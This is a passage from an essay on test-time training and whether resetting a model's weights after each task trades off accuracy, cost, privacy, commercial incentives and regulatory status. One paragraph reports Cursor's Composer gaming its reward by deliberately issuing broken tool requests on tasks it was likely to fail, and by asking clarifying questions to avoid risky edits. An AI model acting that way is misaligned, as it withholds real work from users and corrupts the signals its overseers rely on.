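A model that is reset to θ0 after each task lacks knowledge from earlier tasks that might have helped, and the system uses computing time to teach it the same things again. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, if a model learns a company's accounting software in the morning and relearns it that afternoon after a reset, its answers may be just as good as before but take longer to arrive.

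The computing time is easy to estimate. Suppose adaptation takes 30 seconds and a company has 10,000 similar tasks. With a reset after every task, the system spends 300,000 seconds adapting, or about 83 hours. If one adaptation could serve 100 tasks before each reset, the total would fall to 50 minutes. For N tasks, an adaptation time of c and a reset after every k tasks, the total is

cN/k

so even moderately long episodes save most of the time. Keeping updates can also make each adaptation shorter. With the ten gradient steps per picture that Sun and colleagues used with resets, a set of 50,000 pictures takes 500,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for their one-step version without resets.

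The delay matters most when someone is waiting for the answer. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured how well image classifiers adapt under time limits. In one of their scenarios, pictures arrive in batches at a fixed rate, and the system misses any batch that comes and goes while it is busy. If it handles a fraction α of the batches with accuracy a, its overall score is αa. A frozen model that keeps up with every batch scores its ordinary accuracy a0, so adaptation pays only if

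a > a0/α

A system that misses half the batches has to be twice as accurate as the frozen model on the rest to match it overall. The method that won most often without time limits lost 211 of 240 timed tests. These tests compared adaptation methods, not reset schedules, but the same arithmetic applies to a model that has to relearn something before every answer.

The knowledge lost by resetting is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the tasks have in common. The best measurements, several of them years old, come from image classifiers.

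### Image classifiers on short and long streams

In 2020, Sun and colleagues tested classifiers on streams of pictures, each with one kind of corruption, such as noise, blur or fog. Classifiers reset after each picture were still more accurate than frozen ones, but keeping the updates helped much more, more than tripling the frozen model's accuracy on many kinds of corruption. Accuracy was still rising after 50,000 pictures, although the updates used no labels.

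On frames from separate video clips, keeping the updates instead of resetting hardly improved accuracy. A frozen model trained the same way got 42.4 per cent right, the version with resets 45.2 per cent, and the version without resets 45.4 per cent. The two adapting versions had identical scores in six of the seven categories and differed only on dogs. Almost all the gain over the frozen model therefore came from adapting to the current frame.

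These streams were too short to reveal the main danger of keeping updates. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million pictures in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, such as fog to rain. Most of the methods they tested learn from the classifier's own guesses because they have no correct labels. Learning from a wrong guess can make the classifier more likely to repeat it, and over time it may assign almost every picture to a few categories. All but one of the leading methods they tested eventually collapsed, which Press and colleagues define as becoming less accurate than the same model without adaptation.

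The paper's own method, RDumb, adapts as usual but resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. Each step processes 64 images, so an episode is 64,000 images long. The table gives average accuracy across five sets of tests.

| Method | What carries over | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | 20.5% |
| Batch statistics only | Nothing | 28.9% |
| Tent | All updates | 9.2% |
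| ETA | All updates | 25.8% |
| EATA | All updates, with a pull towards the original weights | 35.5% |
| RDumb | All updates until the next full reset | 37.9% |

The comparison between ETA and RDumb is the most informative about resets, because RDumb uses ETA's training signal and adds resets. On a stream of 750,000 pictures, the difference in accuracy was small, with ETA scoring 43.8 per cent and RDumb 46.5. On the longer streams of medium difficulty, ETA fell to 1.1 per cent while RDumb averaged 38.9.

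EATA is ETA with a weak pull towards the original weights, similar to the partial resets that some researchers favour to limit adaptation. It performed almost as well as RDumb overall. When Press and colleagues repeated the medium-difficulty test on nine networks, full resets did better on seven, and EATA led by less than half a point on the other two. On one of the nine, EATA did worse than the frozen model.

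The "batch statistics" method recalculates a few scaling values for each batch and then discards them, which is a little like resetting after every batch. It beat the frozen model by about eight points but scored nine points lower than RDumb. The two methods also learn in different ways, so this is only a rough sign that carrying some learning over from one batch to the next was useful.

For these classifiers, resetting every 1,000 steps raised accuracy, often by a lot, compared with never resetting. A more sophisticated schedule could still do better, because a full reset discards good updates along with bad ones.

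### Partial resets triggered by signs of collapse

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* compares RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and the ten batches after each full reset, on the hardest of Press and colleagues' streams. About 60 per cent of resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and about 40 per cent lowered it, by 11.6 points. The average immediate effect was therefore a loss of about two points. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to return to its earlier best, which is a fifth of the time until the next reset.

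Leaving out the resets was still far worse. On the same streams, ETA averaged 0.3 per cent without resets and 9.8 per cent with them.

The researchers wanted a system that resets only when the model is in trouble, and only as much as necessary. Their trigger measures how strongly the model's predictions concentrate on a few categories. For each batch t, the system averages the model's raw scores over all the pictures and converts the result into a probability p_c for each category c. It then calculates

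C_t = Σ p_c ln p_c

With 1,000 categories, C_t is about −6.9 if the probabilities are all equal and 0 if a single category gets everything. A high value can be a sign of collapse, but it can also mean that the pictures really do come from a few categories. The system therefore compares C_t with a running average of its earlier values, which I will write as M_{t−1} here, and resets when

C_t > M_{t−1}

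After each reset, the running average restarts from a high value so that the system doesn't immediately reset again. The average then settles towards the normal level for the current stream.

How far C_t exceeds the average determines how many layers the system resets. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. In a 15-layer network, a 50 per cent reset restores the last eight layers. The system also stores an average of the weights from earlier in the stream and, as learning continues, pulls the most important weights back towards it, which recovers some of what the reset erased.

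The researchers added this scheme to ROID, an adaptation method. On the hardest streams, ROID scored 12.5 per cent without added resets, 15.4 per cent with full resets every 1,000 steps, and 22.2 per cent with the partial resets.

They also ran a test that repeated the same four corruptions 20 times, which comes closest to measuring the knowledge that a full reset erases.

| Version of ROID | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 20 |
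|---|---|---|
| No added resets | 35.3% | 38.0% |
| Full resets every 1,000 steps | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| Partial resets when triggered | 35.7% | 43.0% |

The model improved by more than seven points between the first and twentieth time it saw a corruption with partial resets, and barely improved with full resets. But in a similar test with four image styles, the two kinds of reset ended within a point of each other, so full resets don't always cause a large loss when material recurs.

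A developer who resets for safety can't adopt this scheme unchanged, because it triggers a reset when a classifier's predictions fall into too few categories. A language model that had stopped refusing harmful requests might still write varied and fluent text, in which case a trigger of this kind wouldn't cause a reset.

### Choosing an interval

Press and colleagues chose their interval of 1,000 steps by testing several on held-out corruptions. An interval that suits one stream may not suit another. When the corruption changed at regular times, full resets every 1,000 steps raised ROID's accuracy on one set of the hardest streams from 9.6 to 14.0 per cent. In the partial-reset study's test with irregular timing, the same resets lowered accuracy slightly, from 16.5 to 16.0 per cent.

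Resetting too late seems worse than resetting too early. In the test with recurring corruptions, partial resets gave ETA an average accuracy of 36.9 per cent. When the researchers made the system wait for a stronger sign of collapse, accuracy fell to 28.3 per cent, below the 35.9 per cent that ETA reached with no resets. The delay let damaged weights into the stored average, which then pulled later weights towards the damaged ones. In another test, making the trigger more sensitive improved accuracy, even though many of the extra resets were false alarms.

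A simple calculation shows how the two costs trade off. Suppose that each reset leads to r extra mistakes while the model relearns, and that the expected number of mistakes per task rises by d with every task since the last reset. If episodes are long enough for the model to finish relearning, a reset after every k tasks costs about

r/k + dk/2

extra mistakes per task. This is lowest when k = √(2r/d). With r = 2 and d = 0.0001, the best interval is 200 tasks, at a cost of 20 extra mistakes per 1,000 tasks. Resetting after every 100 tasks costs 25, and resetting after every 1,000 costs 52. Near the best interval, a developer can therefore reset twice as often as accuracy alone would suggest and lose little.

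Real damage may not build up so steadily. The customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment behaved normally for about 50 rounds before it began giving refunds. A dangerous answer is much worse than a mislabelled picture, which is another reason to choose a shorter interval than the one that maximises accuracy. A shorter interval also leaves fewer histories to test.

### Language models: little direct evidence

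A language model can gain a lot from test-time training even if the system resets it after every question. In *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) had models write five practice problems similar to the question, with solutions. The system trained an adapter on them for 10 steps, or 40 for the hardest competition problems, then answered the question and reset the model. Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, each of six models gained 5.8 to 7.2 points. Qwen3-4B, for example, went from 36.6 to 42.6 per cent.

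Song and colleagues acknowledge that resetting prevents the model from accumulating knowledge. They suggest that keeping updates could help it specialise in recurring patterns, but they also warn of drift and accumulating errors, since the model writes its own practice solutions and some will be wrong. They did not test a version that keeps its updates, so their results don't show how much performance resetting gives up.

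One of their comparisons suggests resetting the weights might lose little performance. On a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 53.4 per cent by itself, 66.6 per cent with the practice problems but no adapter, and 68.6 per cent with both. The weight changes accounted for only 2 of the roughly 15 points gained. A system that saved useful practice problems as text could perhaps keep most of the benefit and still reset the weights.

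Saxena and colleagues tested this choice between text and weights more directly by putting the answered questions from their belief stories in the prompt instead of training on them. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.4 per cent with the examples in the prompt and 43.1 per cent after training on them, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 60.4 and 40.5 per cent. GPT-oss-20B did better with training, scoring 36.0 per cent, against 28.9 per cent with the examples in the prompt. For some models, a developer who resets the weights but keeps the examples may therefore lose no performance, although stored text can also carry bad habits into later tasks.

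*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether updates for some questions help with others. It used a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a question and produces an adapter for it in a single pass, without gradient steps. Khan, Ramji and colleagues split each of seven benchmarks in half, averaged the adapters generated for questions in the first half, and used the averaged adapter for every question in the second half.

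The shared adapter still worked on the new questions, even though nobody had supplied answers to the old ones. So the adapters made for single questions contained something more general, which a reset after each question would erase.

In one version of the test, this is more surprising than it sounds. Khan and colleagues averaged the adapters' B matrices and A matrices separately before multiplying them. For two questions, the product of the averages is

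¼(B1A1 + B1A2 + B2A1 + B2A2)

Half of these terms combine matrices made for different questions, and with 100 questions, 99 per cent of them do. The adapter probably still worked because the hypernetwork produces similar matrices for similar questions.

The test is weaker evidence about systems that learn continually, because each adapter started from the same base model and none affected the next, so errors couldn't compound as they did in the image streams. Both halves also came from the same benchmark, which favours sharing. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues trained on between 4 and 512 subject areas and compared freshly generated adapters with a single adapter trained in the usual way. On unfamiliar areas, the single adapter kept up when the training data covered few areas but fell behind as the number grew. Sun and colleagues' results for corrupted pictures and video clips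 also suggest that shared learning helps when tasks resemble each other.

Hypernetworks could also remove most of the computation that repeated adaptation requires. Generating an adapter takes one pass through a network of about 300 million weights, so a system can make a new one for every question and then discard it. On five models, the best hypernetwork version that generates adapters directly beat an ordinary adapter trained on the same data by 0.9 to 3.8 points. Training all of the model's weights beat the hypernetwork on three of the five.

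These experiments provide limited evidence about how often to reset a language model. Lu and Kankanhalli's test of saved adapters favoured reuse, and *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* measured how well models predict text, not how well they complete tasks. None of the experiments compared several reset intervals on one language model over a long series of separate tasks. Most of the models had between one and twenty billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

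A better experiment would run a realistic mixture of a company's tasks in several random orders, resetting the weights after every 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks. It would record accuracy and computing time, and test at several points in each episode whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Developers could then see how much performance they lose by resetting more often, and whether doing so helps preserve the model's refusals.

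### Long training for a single answer

For some problems, all the useful learning happens within one long episode. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. For the hardest problems, it generates millions of related variants and learns from them before it finds a proof, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) describes as silver-medal level.

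Once the system has a proof, it no longer needs the adapted weights. Resetting them doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check without trusting the model that wrote it.

TTT-Discover, a method from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also trains on one problem at a time. In a contest to write a faster program for a graphics processor, its attempts improved over 50 training steps until they beat the best human entry. Its final program ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of processor, compared with 1,371 for the human entry. The whole run has to count as one episode, because resetting the weights after every attempt would turn it into 25,600 independent attempts by the base model, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues use as a baseline.

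Resetting the weights after a TTT-Discover run loses little, because the adapted model would be a poor starting point for other work. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, whereas TTT-Discover gives most weight to the best attempts. It needs only one excellent solution, so a run can succeed even if the model's average reward is very low.

The method does limit how far the model moves during the run. When it decides how strongly to reinforce an attempt a, it subtracts

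λ ln(π_θ(a)/π_θ0(a))

where π_θ(a) and π_θ0(a) are the probabilities that the current model and the base model give to the attempt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an attempt is already 100 times as likely as it was under the base model, the system subtracts 4.6λ. This discourages the model from moving far from θ0, but it doesn't set a firm limit.

Relearning can still be expensive. At about $500 a run, solving ten related problems with a reset after each would cost about $5,000. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't test whether learning from one problem would help with the next.

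Checking the final answer doesn't make the run safe. For its mathematical problems, TTT-Discover runs code that the model writes while still learning, so a developer needs to keep that code in a closed environment.

### Errors that build up within one task

Unlike a proof-writing system, an agent that works on files and websites takes actions that matter throughout the task, and any drift along the way matters too. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that update an adapter while they work. The system resets the adapter before each new task. One benchmark, ALFWorld, consists of household tasks described in text, such as finding two objects and putting them somewhere, with a limit of 50 steps. In the other, agents fix problems in real software, with up to 150 calls to the model.

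Every five steps, the system trains the adapter on recent text, such as the agent's own reasoning and actions. This can help the agent remember what it has found. But if the agent gets stuck and repeats itself, the system trains it on the repetition. The update makes the failed action more likely, so the next update contains more of it, and a reset at the end of the task comes too late to stop this.

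Wang and colleagues' remedy is to give repeated text less weight in training. If a token belongs to a three-token sequence that has already appeared f times in earlier updates, its weight is

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

New text has a weight of 1, text that has appeared four times before has a weight of 0.2, and no token's weight falls below 0.05. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B completed the household tasks when it trained on its own reasoning and actions.

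| Adaptation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7% |
| Once, before the task starts | 52.4% |
| Every five steps, all text weighted equally | 53.1% |
| Every five steps, less weight on repeated text | 55.7% |

Adapting during the task helped more than adapting once at the start, but much of the gain depended on controlling repetition. Updating more often, after every step, lowered the success rate to 51.0 per cent even with the same control on repetition, hardly better than no adaptation. On the software tasks, controlling repetition raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 57.8 to 62.7 per cent.

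The experiments also show that drift can appear quickly. Wang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the adapted model's predictions differed from the base model's. The divergence is zero when two models give every token the same probability. In household tasks that ended in failure, it rose above 2.0 when the system weighted all text equally, but stayed below 0.5 when repeated text got less weight. With one update every five steps, a 50-step task allows only about ten updates.

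Adaptation nearly doubled the time needed for 140 household tasks, from 14.6 to 28.3 minutes. The system limited the increase by working on 16 tasks at once and training the adapters on separate processors. A simpler system that did everything in sequence took 186 minutes.

Real tasks can now be much longer than these. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent's own running time can be quite different. If an agent took 2,000 steps on such a task and updated its weights every five steps, it would make 400 updates before the reset. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that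 continued for a year, the longest would grow about tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

A model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents kept repeating themselves in the tasks they failed. A promise to reset "after each task" therefore gives little indication of how far the model may drift during a long task, particularly when the work is going badly.

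A developer could divide a long task into stages, reset the weights after each one, and pass the results on as notes. This would limit drift, but it might also lose some of the benefit of adapting. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write short progress summaries during the household tasks. Training on the summaries raised its success rate from 50.7 to 54.3 per cent, while putting them in the prompt lowered it to 49.3. Saxena and colleagues found the opposite for Llama and Qwen, so the performance lost by relying on notes probably varies with the model and the task. A developer would have to measure this loss before choosing the length of each stage.

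## Why companies would keep useful adaptations

Customers dislike correcting the same mistake twice. If an accounting firm spends an afternoon teaching an AI system how the firm records leases, it will expect the system to remember the next morning. A company that resets its model has to explain why the system forgot, while a competitor that keeps the adaptation can sell a product that seems to learn. Commercial pressure may therefore make it hard for a company to keep resetting its model, even if doing so reduces accuracy only slightly.

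### What a company gains

Some of what a company teaches its system soon goes out of date. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns requests into settings for a computing platform. The best settings for the same request can change as prices and workloads change. Retraining on all the old data after every change would take too many resources, so the model learns from small batches of new data.

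Storing an adaptation costs little compared with repeating the training. An adapter with 20 million weights takes up about 40 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so adapters for 10,000 customers would fit on one ordinary disk. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes a scenario in which companies pay for their own continually updated weights, trained on their code, internal documents and staff messages. The essay compares the cost with a senior engineer's pay of $200,000 or more.

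An adapted product is also harder to leave, especially if the learning is in weights. Notes stored as text can be moved between models. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave Mistral Large the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up on a set of simulated banking tasks, and its success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent when it read Mistral's notes. An adapter can't be moved this way because it works only when added to the base weights it was trained with. A customer who switched providers would have to train a new one, and might not have the records to do it.

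This dependence also causes trouble for the provider. Whenever the provider releases a new base model, it has to retrain or at least retest every customer's adapter, or keep the old model running.

### What companies do now

Keeping what a model has learned can mean several different practices, and a reset after each task rules out only some of them.

| Practice | Who uses the changed weights | Compatible with a reset after each task? |
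|---|---|---|
| Saving one task's weights | Whoever continues that task | Yes, if the company deletes them when the task ends |
| Keeping an adapter for each customer | That customer, in later tasks | No |
| Retraining a shared model on usage data | Everyone, from the next release | Yes, but the starting weights θ0 keep changing |

The best public evidence is about retraining a shared model, and much of it comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or ignored suggestion is a piece of training data. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance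 of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The new Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying the two gives almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, so the benefit to users was mainly fewer interruptions.

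The training method gives Cursor a reason to update its model quickly. The method's calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the current version, so after each update the company has to release the new version to collect data for the next one. In 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 2026) reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Although these gains are modest, a company that can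 repeat them several times a day has little reason to stop.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which the model had tried to use a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately making a broken tool request on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Resetting the weights after each task would not have prevented either habit, because training had put both into the shared model that every task starts from.

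Frequent releases also leave less time to test the adapt-then-answer procedure. Suppose a company with Cursor's five-hour schedule used test-time training and wanted 3,000 clean test episodes before each release. At seven minutes per episode, the tests would take 350 hours of processor time, or 70 processors running for all five hours. A large company could afford that, but it would have to consider the tests worth running. In its post, Cursor mentions tests for significant regressions, including its own coding benchmark, but no tests of refusals.

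Other companies update shared models more slowly. Developer feedback guided GitHub's work on the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant, according to *The road to better completions*. The latest version raised the acceptance rate of suggestions by 12 per cent. Bosch, the German engineering company, says it retrains some of the algorithms in its operations every week.

Adaptation for individual customers is easier to find in factories than in chatbots. MVTec (2025), which makes software for inspecting products with cameras, lets customers retrain an existing classifier with as few as five to ten images, for example when a new supplier's parts are a slightly different colour. Cursor says it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, but has not described a separate adapter for each one.

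For commercial language models, saving the weights from a single task is still mostly a proposal. The Overhang essay suggests that even one task lasting several days could justify a separate copy of the weights, because summaries of a long task lose so much. It also reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said future Gemini models could incorporate Titans, a design whose memory module changes its own weights during use.

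### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Serving everyone from the same weights is much cheaper, because simple batching works and the company doesn't need a system like Yang and colleagues' to keep users apart. The Overhang essay therefore predicts that the first commercial uses will compute updates offline and share them among many users. Cursor's practice fits that prediction. Serving costs may deter companies from giving each customer an adapter, but not from updating a shared model every few hours.

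Updates can also damage skills the model already had. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated planners, the programs that choose a self-driving car's path, on successive groups of new driving logs. Across 12 runs of one planner, driving scores fell and stayed down, but a standard measure of forgetting called backward transfer showed no detectable change. Backward transfer compares a model's final score on each task with its score just after learning that task, so it can miss damage that the first updates did to the deployed model's skills. Li and colleagues instead compare each updated model with the deployed model, as a company would need to do before replacing a product that works.

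Mixing old examples into the new training data can reduce forgetting, but a factory may not be able to keep its old data. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct old data from the model's weights. They tested this on public image collections and on data from a precision-machining process at Bosch, where the aim was to predict when machines need maintenance. They report large gains from adding their method to existing continual-learning methods. Because the baseline models also keep learning but forget more, these gains measure the benefit of forgetting less. To measure the benefit of continual learning itself, a company would also need a comparison with a fixed or regularly reset model.

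The reconstruction has an awkward implication for privacy. An earlier version of the work, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024), explains that training tends to bring some networks to a point where their weights are roughly a weighted sum of gradients on the training examples:

θ ≈ Σ λ_i ∇Φ(θ; x_i)

Here Φ is the network's output, x_i is a training example and λ_i is its weight in the sum. The method searches for examples that make the two sides match. If a company can recover its old data this way, someone who steals the weights may be able to do the same. The public tests used small image collections, so they are far from showing that a customer's contracts could be recovered from a large language model. Still, deleting the original files doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

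Removing one fact from weights is harder than deleting a line of text. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, trained adapters on simulated histories of users' lives, in which some facts, such as a profession, last for years and others, such as today's lunch, expire within days. The best ordinary continual-learning method gave the right answer for 82 per cent of the facts that were still valid, but never answered "Unknown" when asked about expired ones.

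Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's own adapter stores each fact in two of 32 columns of numbers and shrinks each column over time:

column ← column × e^(−Δt/τ)

Δt is the time since the last event, and τ sets how quickly the column fades. This adapter recognised 59 per cent of expired facts as expired, but its accuracy on valid facts fell to 68 per cent. Fading also doesn't let a company delete a particular fact on request. Wiping the fact's two columns could damage many other facts, because each of the 496 possible pairs of columns shares a column with 60 others. A company with a separate adapter for each customer can at least delete the whole file when the customer leaves, but it has no such file if it trains a shared model on everyone's data. This matters for customers and for any legal duty to erase personal data.

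### How much text can do instead

A company could avoid most of these problems by resetting the weights and keeping written notes. Tablan and colleagues tested this on 97 banking tasks, running each four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule for later use. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without notes, 10.3 per cent when its only feedback was whether it had succeeded, and 17.0 per cent when it also received the correct steps after a failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

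Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company and used its product, so they have an interest in the result, but they have released the data. More importantly, the agents improved only when they repeated a task. They did no better on their first attempt at a task, even when the store held lessons from most of the other tasks.

Notes can help with new questions when the questions depend on shared definitions. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes a system that learns what the terms in a database mean and how its owners report figures. The number of correct answers to 146 new questions rose from 20 to 53 with no change to the language model. But a larger, unfiltered store of rules did worse than a selected one. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested an agent that moved database code from one system to another. Its score rose only from 0.141 to 0.155 as its memory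 grew to 311 entries, almost none of which recorded a verified solution.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared notes and weights on the same scale. Their test uses coloured-grid puzzles like those of Akyürek and colleagues. The system meets 25 hidden rules over 200 rounds, with a new grid each time. It pays one point for every wrong answer and every extra example it asks for, and 16 points if it fails. Afterwards the researchers freeze the system and test it on fresh grids for the 25 familiar rules and on 100 new rules. The saving is

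S = (U0 − U)/U0

where U is what the system spends and U0 is what the same system spends if the researchers wipe its memory before every puzzle. A system that gains nothing from its past scores zero.

| System | What it kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Examples it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
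| Qwen3.5-9B | A trained adapter | 57% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes, with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |

Stored text and programs worked well for familiar rules if the system received good instructions about what to save. Only the adapter clearly helped with new rules, since the 7 per cent for guided notes could be due to chance. However, the adapter had an advantage because Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model that could read expert guidance. Lenton and colleagues' attempts to train the weights without such a teacher failed.

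A written rule is probably enough for the accounting firm with its leases. A company that wants its model to become generally better at unfamiliar work has more reason to train weights and to pool its customers' data. In Lenton and colleagues' experiments, an adapter trained on the puzzles of two or four users did better on new rules than one trained on a single user's. Pooling data weakens the separation between users that a reset provides.

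### A forecast about competition

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a LessWrong series on continual learning, considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will give the public access to agents whose weights can change without limit or explanation. But it predicts that someone will openly release such an agent once continual learning is common. If that agent is much more capable than agents with limited, readable updates, companies that would otherwise have kept to those limits may feel they have to offer one too.

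Part of this has already happened. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals leading models at a fraction of the price. Any competitor can download the same starting weights, so Cursor's records of how people use its product are one of the few things it has that others can't copy. This example shows that openly released weights can support a competitive commercial product, but not that unlimited learning after release would give a large advantage, which the writers' forecast depends on.

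The writers otherwise expect companies to use their most capable models in-house and give outside access only to trusted partners for difficult research. This also depends on regulators not objecting to a large gap between what companies use internally and what they sell, and the writers are unsure how likely that is. If companies did this, outsiders could learn little about a company's most capable system from its promise to reset the public product. That system might be writing the code for the next release while its own weights kept changing.

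### Checking a promise to reset

An outsider with an ordinary account could look for signs that something carries over between episodes. The simplest test is to teach the system an invented fact, such as a random six-digit code for a fictional warehouse, and ask for it in a later episode. A correct answer would be very unlikely to come from luck, but the code could have survived in either weights or notes, so the tester should first turn off any memory feature. The tester would also need to know whether the company had released a new shared model in the meantime.

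A less obvious change takes far more testing to detect. Suppose keeping the updates raises the success rate on some kind of task from 50 to 55 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, the tester would need about 1,600 episodes on an account with a history and another 1,600 on fresh accounts.

Finding no difference wouldn't prove that the company resets anything. In Continual-ARC, Qwen3.5-9B kept its own notes for the whole series of puzzles, yet its saving on familiar rules was −1 per cent. Its results looked just like those of a system wiped every time. Kept changes can be useless for the task and still affect refusals, so a test for carry-over should include harmful requests as well as ordinary work.

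Stronger evidence would require the company's help. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of θ0, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and log the hash of the weights loaded at the start of every episode. The log alone would show only what the company wrote in it, but some processors can sign a statement of which software and files they have loaded, which would let an auditor check the log independently. The company would also need to hash the adapter and the optimizer's state.

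An auditor could also replay past episodes, as an investigator would after a failure, and compare the results with the recorded answers. The auditor doesn't have to replay everything. If the company skipped the reset in a fraction q of episodes, and each skipped reset changed the answer enough to notice, the chance of catching at least one in n random replays is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If replaying an episode would reveal a kept adaptation in 1 per cent of cases, 300 replays would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This works only if the company can't choose which episodes appear in the log or edit them later. The company could give the customer a signed receipt with every answer, containing a hash of the log entry, so that a missing or altered entry could be detected. Someone outside the company would also have to read customers' data to replay the episodes, unless customers agreed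 to check their own.

These checks test whether each episode started from θ0, but a company could restore θ0 perfectly every time and still keep a copy of the adapted weights, θ', for later training. Verifying that it deleted θ' is harder. An auditor would have to inspect the code and every place the server can write to, and could still miss a copy made by some other route. Customers would mostly have to rely on a contract that forbids keeping the copy and on penalties large enough to outweigh its value.

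Some companies may find it worthwhile to offer evidence that their models don't retain customers' documents. A law firm or hospital that worries about its documents reaching other customers may prefer a provider with such evidence, and may accept having to repeat some corrections in return.

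## Whether regulators would count a resetting model as unchanged

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that looks for signs of cancer on chest scans. Before reading a scan, the program takes a few gradient steps on it to help adjust for differences between patients and scanners. It then gives its reading and resets its weights to θ0. The program changes its weights hundreds of times a day, but a doctor who submits the same scan in January and again in June gets identical readings.

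Whether a regulator would call a resetting model unchanged depends on how the rules define a change. Some definitions are based on the output, while others are based on the software itself, the design, or whether the developer planned the change. None mentions weights that change during a task and then return to their starting values.

### The US definition of "locked" software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. In 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that learn, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, the learning software it had allowed onto the market typically used algorithms "locked" before sale.

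The paper's main text defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and so applies "a fixed function". A second definition, in a footnote, adds the condition that the algorithm "does not change with use".

The scan reader meets the main definition because its adapt-then-answer procedure always gives the same reading for the same scan. The footnote is harder to apply because it depends on what "the algorithm" means. The whole procedure doesn't change with use, but the trained network changes with every scan. The FDA's examples of locked algorithms (look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers) don't settle which meaning applies.

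A model's answers can also vary while its weights stay fixed. Most chatbots have fixed weights but choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time.

| System | Same result for the same input? | Weights fixed in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scan reader | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen chatbot that chooses words at random | No | Yes |
| Scan reader that resets | Yes, if any random numbers are fixed | No |
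| Scan reader that keeps its adaptations | Not reliably | No |

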